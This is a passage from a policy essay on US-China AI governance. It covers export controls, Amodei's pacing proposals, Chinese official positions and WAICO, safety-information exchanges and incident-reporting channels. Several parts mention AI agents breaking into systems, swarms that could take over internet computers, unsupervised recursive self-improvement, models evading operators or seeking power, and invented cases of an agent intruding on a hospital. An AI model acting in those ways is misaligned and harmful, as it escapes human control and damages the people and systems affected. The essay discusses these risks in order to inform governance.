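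It is also uncertain whether tighter controls would produce the lead McGuire wants. He expects China to make only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, puts total American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, which would mean China has about 6% as much. The first figure covers production and the second covers total computing power, but the gap between them suggests that Chinese companies rely heavily on American chips, so tighter controls could reduce their computing power further. But their best models trail American ones by only about six and a half months, even with far less computing power. Part of the reason is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one, and chip controls do not prevent that.

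A lead in models may not decide the contest. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models a year or two behind America's and putting them into robots, drones and missile systems faster than the Americans do. If this is right, China could tolerate McGuire's pressure for years without feeling a need to negotiate.

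The November rules against remote access to advanced chips moved policy closer to what McGuire favors. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen, but the rules have not led China to make an offer.

### Slowing down at home first

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing American companies without waiting for China. Under this "pacing," companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

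He gives two reasons for the change. AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. And after agents broke into Hugging Face, he became convinced that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. In September he feared that such a swarm might be able to take over computers across the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. Now he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce those risks.

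His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
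3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Bauschard reports Amodei's view that, in the second step, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them and could come to dominate democracies militarily. But Amodei wants a slowdown of a year or two, and estimates of the lead run from six to nine months. The plan therefore works only if the lead grows or China slows down too, so he also asks for tighter chip controls and action against smuggling and distillation. He thinks these measures would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

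*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines legislation for the domestic steps. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and use inside the company. The most novel proposal, meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. As a first step, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has delayed its next large training run by six weeks.

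The second essay says less about China. It repeats that the United States should seek coordination without loosening export controls, and it still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a domestic slowdown cannot gain enough time. Using its model, the group estimates, with high uncertainty, that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland and his colleagues think that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. They would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard for a deal. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it.

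thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would answer his fear that authoritarian states would get ahead. He would then have to rest his case on AI's benefits and on his belief that companies can build it safely.

The Toda Peace Institute objects to the coalition itself. It argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, they will cross borders, so a coalition of democracies cannot govern them. The institute wants a UN process on verification to begin before the next big advance in AI, and the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to have a central role in setting the standards. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition could then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

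The institute is right that countries outside the club would bear the risks without having agreed to them. But its plan needs the consent of the United States, whose president had just rejected international control at the UN, while Amodei's first two steps need no foreign consent. Those steps could also help the institute's cause, because evaluators checking an American company from the inside would develop methods that a later treaty could use.

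### The cost of any limit

Another objection is that any limit would delay AI's benefits, even if China complied perfectly. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He sees this as a reason to pace AI rather than pause it. Trump opposes doing either because of the growth that would be lost.

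How much harm a limit does depends on how long it lasts. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, and that a limit delays this by one year. Then 30 million more people would die, or about 0.4% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the limit is worth it if it cuts the risk of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. A 20-year limit would have to cut the risk by about 7 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might therefore accept even a 20-year limit, but someone who puts it at 0.1% should reject even a one-year limit.

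A narrower limit would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want any intervention to target only the research that could do serious and irreversible harm, while existing AI spreads as fast as possible. Hospitals and drug companies could then keep using the models they have. Fist, Khan and colleagues, several of whom work at the Institute for Progress, are still not sure that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks, but they favour extending the American lead to gain time and negotiating leverage.

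They also warn that badly designed regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. Large firms can pay for audits and wait 90 days more easily than start-ups can, and a common speed limit would make it harder for anyone to overtake the leader. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that it would let developers work on safety without giving up their commercial position.

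### Who would profit

A slowdown in AI development could protect Anthropic's lead. Dave Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he does not think the industry should police itself. Export controls would also hurt Chinese companies whose cheaper models compete with Anthropic's. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, says technology companies have an incentive to make AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is (Sputnik, *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'*, 2026).

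People who oppose limits and controls have money at stake too. Nvidia sells the chips that these measures would restrict, and Chinese AI companies need those chips to keep up. Hochberg and Dodge recommend support for American and allied manufacturers, which would benefit Hochberg's industry.

These interests are a reason to look at what each person would give up under their own proposal, though they do not show that anyone is wrong. Anthropic has given up little through its voluntary steps so far. Lifland's group estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic would give up much more under the law that Amodei proposes, since it would let the government block the company's models.

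## The view from China: shared governance without a ceiling on development

Chinese officials want international rules for AI and often say that people must stay in control of it. But their main proposals do not limit how capable AI systems may become or how fast companies may develop them. They hold that every country has a right to develop AI and should have a say in the rules. Many also suspect that Americans who call for a slowdown want to keep China behind the United States. Some Chinese scientists go further than their government and have publicly endorsed limits on the most dangerous kinds of AI.

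### The official texts

In October 2023, Xi proposed the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), China's basic text on the subject. It is only a declaration, but its main ideas have recurred in Chinese statements ever since.

The right to development is the part of China's position that matters most for a limit. China holds that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". In Chinese diplomacy, "social system" means how a country is ruled, so a one-party state has as good a claim to the technology as a democracy. Developing countries have argued similarly for decades. The UN General Assembly declared a general right to development in 1986, and only the United States voted against it.

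Chinese diplomats also want all states to have an equal say, preferably through the United Nations. In the initiative, they support more weight for developing countries, UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, and decisions by consensus. Consensus would protect China from losing a vote, but it would also let any reluctant government hold up a limit.

They oppose closed groups, a reference mainly to American ones. They object to "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries, and to "unilateral coercive measures", a common Chinese term for sanctions and export controls. Three days before the ministry published the text, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on chip sales to China.

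The initiative also demands that AI always remain under human control. It calls on developers to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace, and on governments to test AI and manage it according to its level of risk. It does not define human control. A company might meet the demand by keeping an off switch, or it might have to prove that its model will never resist being switched off, which nobody can do today.

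The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published by the foreign ministry in July 2025, has thirteen points. Most are about building AI and spreading it faster. Under these, governments should encourage "bold experimentation and exploration", build data centres and power supplies more quickly, and remove barriers to technology. Only one point is mainly about safety, and it covers risk assessment, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats, and emergency response. Americans who want a treaty would welcome most of these safety measures as a first step, but none of them would stop a laboratory from training a more capable model.

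Xi went a little further in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and need early-warning and emergency systems. He also compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", which is a fair summary of Chinese policy. In the same passage as his call for human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) notes that the United States justifies its chip controls on national security grounds.

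Xi repeated the call for human control at the White House on 24 September. Trump had posted beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Trump's claim about China was about half right, since neither leader has offered to slow development, but Xi wants a common global framework and Trump rejects one.

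### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most concrete proposal is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it put forward in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. Iran, Vietnam and several others signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by 12 August China counted 38 founding members.

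Unlike the initiative, this agreement is a treaty. Anna Sytnik, a Russian expert who advises on the BRICS group of countries, describes its terms in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). Any state may join. Each member has one vote on a council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. It has no standing body of independent scientists, and members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. It can accept money from governments and companies, and the agreement sets no cap on any one donor's share. China, as host and sponsor, could therefore gain much more influence than its single vote gives it.

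WAICO's purpose is to coordinate standards, train specialists and run joint projects, which is what many of its members want. In his July speech Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. An organisation like this might one day host talks on a ceiling, but no G7 or EU country has joined, and WAICO would have no scientific body of its own to judge whether a model had exceeded the ceiling.

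As of early December, it is unclear whether the World AI Cooperation Agreement is in force. China became the first founding member to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), published on 10 November. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру, a Russian business site.

Kazakhstan may be the first country to find out whether it can belong to both the American and Chinese camps. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the supply chains for AI and chips, and a month later it became a founding member of WAICO. The WAICO agreement allows members to belong to both. But Sytnik writes that Washington has drafted a warning that countries could lose their place in the American system if they also join the Chinese one. If Washington carried out that threat, Beijing could cite it as a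 good example of the exclusive groups it complains about.

The Business Times opinion article *Waico* (2026) says that Western observers tend to dismiss WAICO as a show, but argues that it can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. That is plausible for technical standards, since a country that trains its engineers on Chinese systems will probably keep using them. This influence would not affect what the leading laboratories build.

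### Why calls for a slowdown meet suspicion

China's foreign ministry responded to the American slowdown proposals on 14 September, two days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and asked all parties to promote "open and inclusive development" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). In the quoted remarks, he did not address whether a slowdown would make AI safer.

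An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily called the support of Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for a slowdown a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. The editorial argued that chip controls had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, so the Americans were now trying to restrict software. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that Global Times, also a state newspaper, accused Amodei of wanting to shut China out of AI governance and warned that excluding China from AI innovation would itself raise the risk of losing control.

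Amodei's own plan gives a basis for the suspicion, since it pairs a slowdown at home with tighter chip controls on China. McGuire refuses to bargain over those controls. A Chinese official who reads these proposals together could reasonably conclude that the United States is offering to slow down somewhat while China gives up chips.

American opponents of a treaty fear the reverse, that a limit would let China catch up. Which fear is justified depends on the design. A fixed ceiling at the level American companies have already reached would let Chinese companies close the gap. A common speed limit would preserve the gap by holding both countries to the same rate. The gap would grow if American companies slowed down slightly while chip controls slowed Chinese companies down more. Dodge and Hochberg worry about a fixed ceiling, while the Chinese editorials attack Amodei's combination of pacing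 and chip controls.

A fixed ceiling for everyone would therefore be compatible with equal rights to develop AI, at least on paper. But China would still depend on American permission to buy the best chips, so it would reach the ceiling later and have less computing power to run its models once it got there. Beijing would probably want relief from export controls as part of any such deal, whereas November's American rules against remote access to chips have tightened restrictions.

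Removing the chip controls might not be enough to persuade China to accept a ceiling, though. China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, by Xinhua's figures, and the government relies on AI for growth. In 2024 the science minister, Yin Hejun, revived an old party slogan that development is China's greatest source of security, according to Mint's *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* (2024). Officials who believe that have a reason to resist a ceiling even if China can buy any American chip.

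### The Hong Kong forum

Amodei and Altman published new essays on 30 November 2026. In early December, Chinese experts responded to the American proposals in more detail at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. A panel there rejected a general slowdown but discussed recursive self-improvement at length, according to the Free Press Journal, which relayed a South China Morning Post report.

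Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals without human involvement.

Gao opposes a slowdown, but his exception is still a limit on development itself. A government following his advice could forbid a company to build a system that might rewrite its own goals, however useful the system was. His proposal overlaps with what Choussat and Khoja want from a treaty and with Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but they are not the same. For example, an AI agent could design a more capable successor as its owners had asked, without changing its goals or exceeding its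 design. Amodei would make the company wait before using that successor for further AI research, while Gao might see nothing to restrict.

Gao's rule may also be hard to enforce. Xue Lan, who heads an institute on AI governance at Tsinghua University and moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. He considers recursive self-improvement already under way, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. MIRI's researchers chose to limit computing power for much the same reason, since a developer can measure it before training starts. If Xue is right, a rule based only on what a system can do would often take effect too late.

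Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with a stake in the outcome. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and wanted the law to require companies to report incidents. He also urged the United States and China to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other. Triolo and others have found that the new incident channel settles neither question.

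His comparison supports more restraint than he seems to want. An airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until a regulator certifies it, and regulators can ground a whole fleet after a crash. If governments treated frontier AI the same way, they would decide when a company could release a model, regardless of market demand. Aviation rules do leave companies free to design ever better aircraft, which is presumably why the comparison appeals to him, since he opposes a ceiling.

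### Chinese scientists who support limits

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have endorsed stricter rules than these. They have done so mainly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that a system must not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They also called on researchers to shut down models that appeared to seek power or deceive people.

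The Chinese participants were close to both industry and the state. They included Xue Lan; Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI; and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. All three helped draft the statement, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024). A few months later Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, said that AI posed a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, also thinks AI may threaten the human race.

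They face influential opponents at home. Zhu Songchun, a party adviser who runs a state-backed programme to build human-level AI, has compared its importance to that of Mao's campaign to build nuclear weapons and missiles. Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown, Mint reported in September, whereas more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed the American petition on pacing. This difference is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers believe, because publicly contradicting the foreign ministry carries risks for them that an engineer in San Francisco does not face.

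Xue's views show that someone can support red lines without supporting a slowdown. In 2024 he helped draft a ban on unsupervised AI self-improvement. In Hong Kong he favoured watching models' behaviour closely over slowing development. He may have changed his mind, but the two positions are consistent for someone who thinks that most AI progress is safe and only a few kinds of system need to be banned.

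### Commitment or diplomacy

Beijing's language about human control could reflect real concern, or it could mainly serve to win support abroad and put pressure on Washington.

The best evidence of real concern comes from inside China. On the day that the foreign ministry accused Americans of fearmongering, a Chinese standards body published an AI safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework said that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement, and that the possibility that it would outrun human control "demands attention and vigilance". This is close to Amodei's diagnosis, and it appeared in a technical document that foreign voters were unlikely to read. In 2024 party leaders held study sessions on AI risk, and a state funding body began to offer grants for alignment research. An American official also told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks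 at the White House reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology.

But these commitments require little of Beijing. The principle that AI should stay under human control is uncontroversial, and a government can endorse it without restricting a single company. In three years of official texts, Beijing has not named any capability it would forbid or any level at which it would cap computing power. The emphasis also changes with the audience. On 19 November, Xi raised human control in his private meeting with Trump. In his published remarks to the APEC leaders that day, *Building an Asia-Pacific Community* (Xi, 2026), he called AI an engine of growth and encouraged its "broad application", but did not mention control.

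Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and officials have long used the phrase "secure and controllable" for computer systems that foreign suppliers cannot tamper with or cut off. Xi applied the phrase to AI in July. A call for controllable AI may therefore express a fear that AI will escape human control, a wish for independence from American suppliers, or the party's interest in controlling what chatbots tell Chinese citizens.

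Beijing's support for openness has limits too. In July 2026 Chinese officials were considering making laboratories delay the release of models that contained sensitive technology and restrict foreigners' access to them, according to The Standard's *China tightens DeepSeek and other AI models*. They worried that rivals could use the technology against China, which is the same national security argument that Xi criticises when Americans make it. The discussions also suggest that the government is willing to hold back its own companies when it sees a danger to the state.

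The evidence suggests that Chinese leaders worry about losing control of AI but are not yet prepared to give up development to prevent it. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, blames part of the problem on relations with Washington. At the Paris summit in February 2025, she said that worsening relations were harming joint work on risk just as the science advanced, according to Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* (2025). Beijing could show more commitment without waiting for relations to improve. For example, it could turn its standards body's warning about recursive self-improvement into a legal duty for Chinese laboratories to report signs of it and stop work until a regulator had examined them.

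## The view that each country should act on its own and exchange safety information

Some American experts on China would leave limits aside for now but still talk to Beijing about making AI safer. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, thinks a binding agreement with real force is probably impossible at present, but that the two countries can reduce a good deal of risk without one.

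Under this approach, each government makes its own AI companies safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other government does. The most important decisions are therefore domestic. Contact between the two countries is less important, but it lets them share useful methods and see what precautions the other takes. Sheehan cares less about whether the two countries adopt the same rules, because even leading scientists do not yet know how to keep more capable systems safe. A treaty that wrote today's methods into law might lock in poor ones.

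Sheehan expects both countries to learn from each other. American researchers have worked longer on testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator. Chinese regulators have spent four years running a system in which companies must register and test their models. Sheehan doesn't want the United States to copy that system, much of which exists to control information, but he thinks American officials could learn from how it works.

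### Confidence without trust

Sheehan wants each government to gain confidence in the other's understanding of the technology, its risks and how to reduce them, but he does not ask either to trust the other's intentions.

If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes the danger of models evading human control very seriously, the statement alone is weak evidence that it does. But if his experts can explain how they test for this danger, which results worried them and what they changed afterwards, an American specialist can judge whether they have done the work. Such an explanation is harder to fake than a pledge, but it shows only that they understand the danger. A government may understand a danger and still accept it for the sake of a lead. Sheehan concedes this, and would combine what officials learn in the talks with an analysis of the other side's interests.

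He also hopes that contact will calm the race a little, because leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards tend to assume it has none. This works only if the safeguards turn out to be better than leaders feared. If American officials learned that Chinese laboratories barely tested their models, or Chinese officials learned how much American testing is voluntary, they would have good reason to worry more.

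### Which methods to share

Some safety methods also make a model more capable. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable." If direct technical exchanges seem too risky, he would limit the conversation to general approaches to testing.

Nobody can measure safety in percentages like these, but the numbers illustrate what would happen if the two countries applied the rule repeatedly. If each technique removed a quarter of the remaining risk, ten of them would remove about 94% of the original risk and make the model about 22% more capable. Someone who mainly fears accidents would gladly accept that, but someone more worried about the Chinese military might not, because a more reliable model is also more useful to an army.

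Many techniques make AI both safer and more useful. For example, companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers developed this method partly for safety, but it also made chatbots far more useful. A committee applying Sheehan's rule in advance could easily have misjudged it.

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) instead sorts information by type. Singer, also at Carnegie, would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem before release. He says they should not share the prompts they use to draw sensitive data out of models, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He wants American officials to prepare with the AI companies, which know best what a given answer would reveal, while allowing for the companies' own interests.

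Singer's line is easier to apply than a ratio. He also has some evidence that a Chinese counterpart now exists for such a conversation. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's.

### Talks without bargaining

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want specialists from government agencies to meet often and exchange information without either side giving anything up in return. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, suggest starting with a short list of technical problems:

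- AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks;
- AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use;
- errors, such as defective code, that could badly damage critical infrastructure.

Proponents of this view would keep export controls and Chinese access to the best American models off the agenda. The two sides could work on the security of open models, which anyone can download and modify. But proponents think Americans should not press China to stop releasing such models, because Beijing would take this as an attempt to hold its industry back.

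Supporters of this view think any joint statement should follow the model of the 2024 US-China statement on human control over nuclear weapons. They say each government had already decided on the policy for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and where to announce it.

Chinese experts have proposed a similar agenda. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, suggests organising the talks around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two match the American list closely, but the third is much broader and includes risks such as mass job losses. McGlynn and Ding (2025) compared more than 40 AI policy and company documents from the two countries and also found common ground in the risks described and the proposals for governing them.

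Finding the right people to send may be harder than finding a subject to discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials paired with technical experts, partly because the 2024 Geneva talks brought American technical staff together with Chinese diplomats. But according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution is clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on their release or discussing the risks with China. Authority in Beijing is also split among many bodies, so an expert from either country could explain a test well but have no power to make any company run it.

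### Trading chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would relax its export controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer would reject any such deal, and Sheehan says American officials should walk away if China wants to discuss nothing else. He argues that making AI safe takes a long and sincere effort, which a government will not make if it sees safety as a concession to a foreign power.

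This is a good argument against rewarding China for being careful, but a weaker one against rewarding it for accepting a limit on training runs. A laboratory can run a safety test carelessly and report that it passed, but a training run either exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP or doesn't, whatever the laboratory's motives. China could still drop its promise at any time, while the chips it had already received would stay useful for years. The United States could reduce that risk by selling the chips in small batches.

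MacCarthy and Schonander add the condition that the United States should not use the safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do.

In practice, safety and trade are hard to separate, because the officials who lead the AI dialogue also bargain over tariffs and minerals.

### A worked case: what counts as an incident

This approach favours measures like the incident channel agreed in September. Besides defining an incident, the two governments would have to decide who staffs the channel and what happens after an alert. They had not announced either decision by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

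They could start from a definition in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is tampered with or misused. It must also endanger life or property in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. This leaves out slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse at its job.

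Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that a Californian law, SB 53, uses other thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They think thresholds based on harm miss dangerous events whose effects come later. Their own framework therefore includes a short list of events that officials must escalate at once, even if nobody has been hurt: a model helps someone towards a weapon of mass destruction, someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a developer loses control of its system. They took the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

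The table applies four possible rules to three invented events. One of the rules is Triolo's proposal to report any unauthorised access by an agent. In the first event, an American company's agent enters the private pages of a Chinese health website during a test but takes nothing. In the second, an agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers for two days, though nobody is hurt. In the third, criminals steal the weights of a frontier model but have not yet used them.

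| Rule for reporting | Website entered | Hospital shut down | Weights stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's figures for deaths, injuries and damage | No | No | No |
| Definition by Elmgren and Koh | No | Unclear | Probably |
| Triolo's access rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Immediate list by Gomez and colleagues | Probably | Probably | Yes |

California's figures are far too high for a warning system. The definition by Elmgren and Koh is better, but two officials could disagree about whether one hospital needs a "large-scale" response. A workable rule would probably list a few events that always require a call and set a much lower threshold for harm. Even that would have gaps. When Gomez and colleagues tried their full framework on ten cases, it escalated five and produced a lower-level alert for two. It discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

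Countries that exchange safety information must also decide who reports it. The usual precedent is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, which exchange notices required by arms control treaties. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that the comparison is imperfect because those notices concern what governments do themselves, whereas AI incidents happen inside private companies. Al-Sayed therefore agrees with Triolo that a channel needs domestic rules for companies. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies in the United States notify a government agency of incidents.

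Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped, but they would set up the channel anyway, since improving reporting and setting up the channel both take time. That is reasonable as long as nobody takes a lack of reports through the channel as proof that there were no accidents.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department handle the American side of the link between governments, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models from the main American laboratories. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes have often disrupted military contacts. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University instead proposes a military hotline because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to step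 in, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Calls on the existing defence telephone link need 48 hours' notice. A faster link still wouldn't help if nobody answered, and American calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and an aircraft collision near Hainan in 2001.

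In the hospital case, the company would tell CAISI, and the State Department would tell the Chinese foreign ministry which computers the agent had entered, when, and whether it was still running. Beijing would also want to know whether anyone had ordered the attack. Elmgren and Koh would keep questions of blame out of the channel, but a warning without that information would do little to prevent retaliation. The hospital would want to know how the agent got in, which the Americans would probably be least willing to reveal.

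None of this requires a treaty, because each country could write its own reporting law. Only the definition of a reportable incident would have to match. If the United States reported every unauthorised entry while China reported only serious damage, Americans would send many more warnings than they received and might wrongly conclude that China was hiding accidents.

### What a rival could learn

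People who put the American lead first object that even these exchanges could help China. A good test for a dangerous ability describes what a model must be able to do, so a developer could use the test as a target. Trust is also low. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the outputs of American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless.

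Chinese officials may also be cautious because they suspect that questions about a laboratory's tests are attempts to learn how good its models are.

Singer's restrictions would deal with the most obvious leaks but not all of them. A government that asks detailed questions about one kind of failure reveals that it has seen or fears that failure. The case for accepting these leaks is strongest for accidents that could cross the border, because a badly tested Chinese AI agent that breaks into an American hospital harms Americans too.

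### The race continues

Those who want limits make the opposite complaint, that the approach leaves the race as it is. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, accepts this in the Indian Express article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*. He still considers incident warnings the most feasible step, since neither side would have to give up its place in the race.

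Separate national action works best when a country's own precautions protect it, but they cannot protect it from an AI model that escapes from a developer in another country. If a single escape could be catastrophic, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, who may know every shared safety method and still skip the tests to save time.

Defenders of small steps reply that larger agreements usually grow out of them. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* gives civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance as examples. Larger agreements can follow quickly, but it may take a disaster to prompt them. Governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl.

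A warning system could also lead towards limits. An article in Lawfare proposed an AI version of the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, under which the two governments might also tell each other about major training runs. They could still train whatever they liked, but they would have to agree on what counts as a major run, and a ceiling on training runs would need the same definition.

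Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops. In that case, he writes, the two countries would have to adapt quickly, but he does not say how they would know that the time had come. Waiting for proof could leave them too little time, because a treaty takes years to negotiate and AI might become dangerous much sooner, as Amodei fears. The governments could reduce the delay by having their experts draft the definitions and inspection methods for a limit now, before either country decides to accept one.

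## Have limits on human cloning and gene editing held across political systems?

In practice, neither China nor any major democracy lets doctors create a cloned or genetically edited baby. People who want an agreed limit on AI often cite this as proof that rival governments can give up a technology. The limit on cloning appears to have held, since nobody has produced evidence of a cloned child. A Chinese scientist broke the limit on editing in 2018, and China sent him to prison. But no treaty binds China or the United States to either limit, and neither country lost much military or commercial advantage by holding back.

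### What the limits forbid

Reproductive cloning would produce a child with almost the same DNA as someone who already exists, like an identical twin born years later. A scientist replaces an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all of its DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell from the person being cloned. If the egg grows into an embryo, a doctor transfers it to a womb. In 1996, Scottish researchers used this method to make Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

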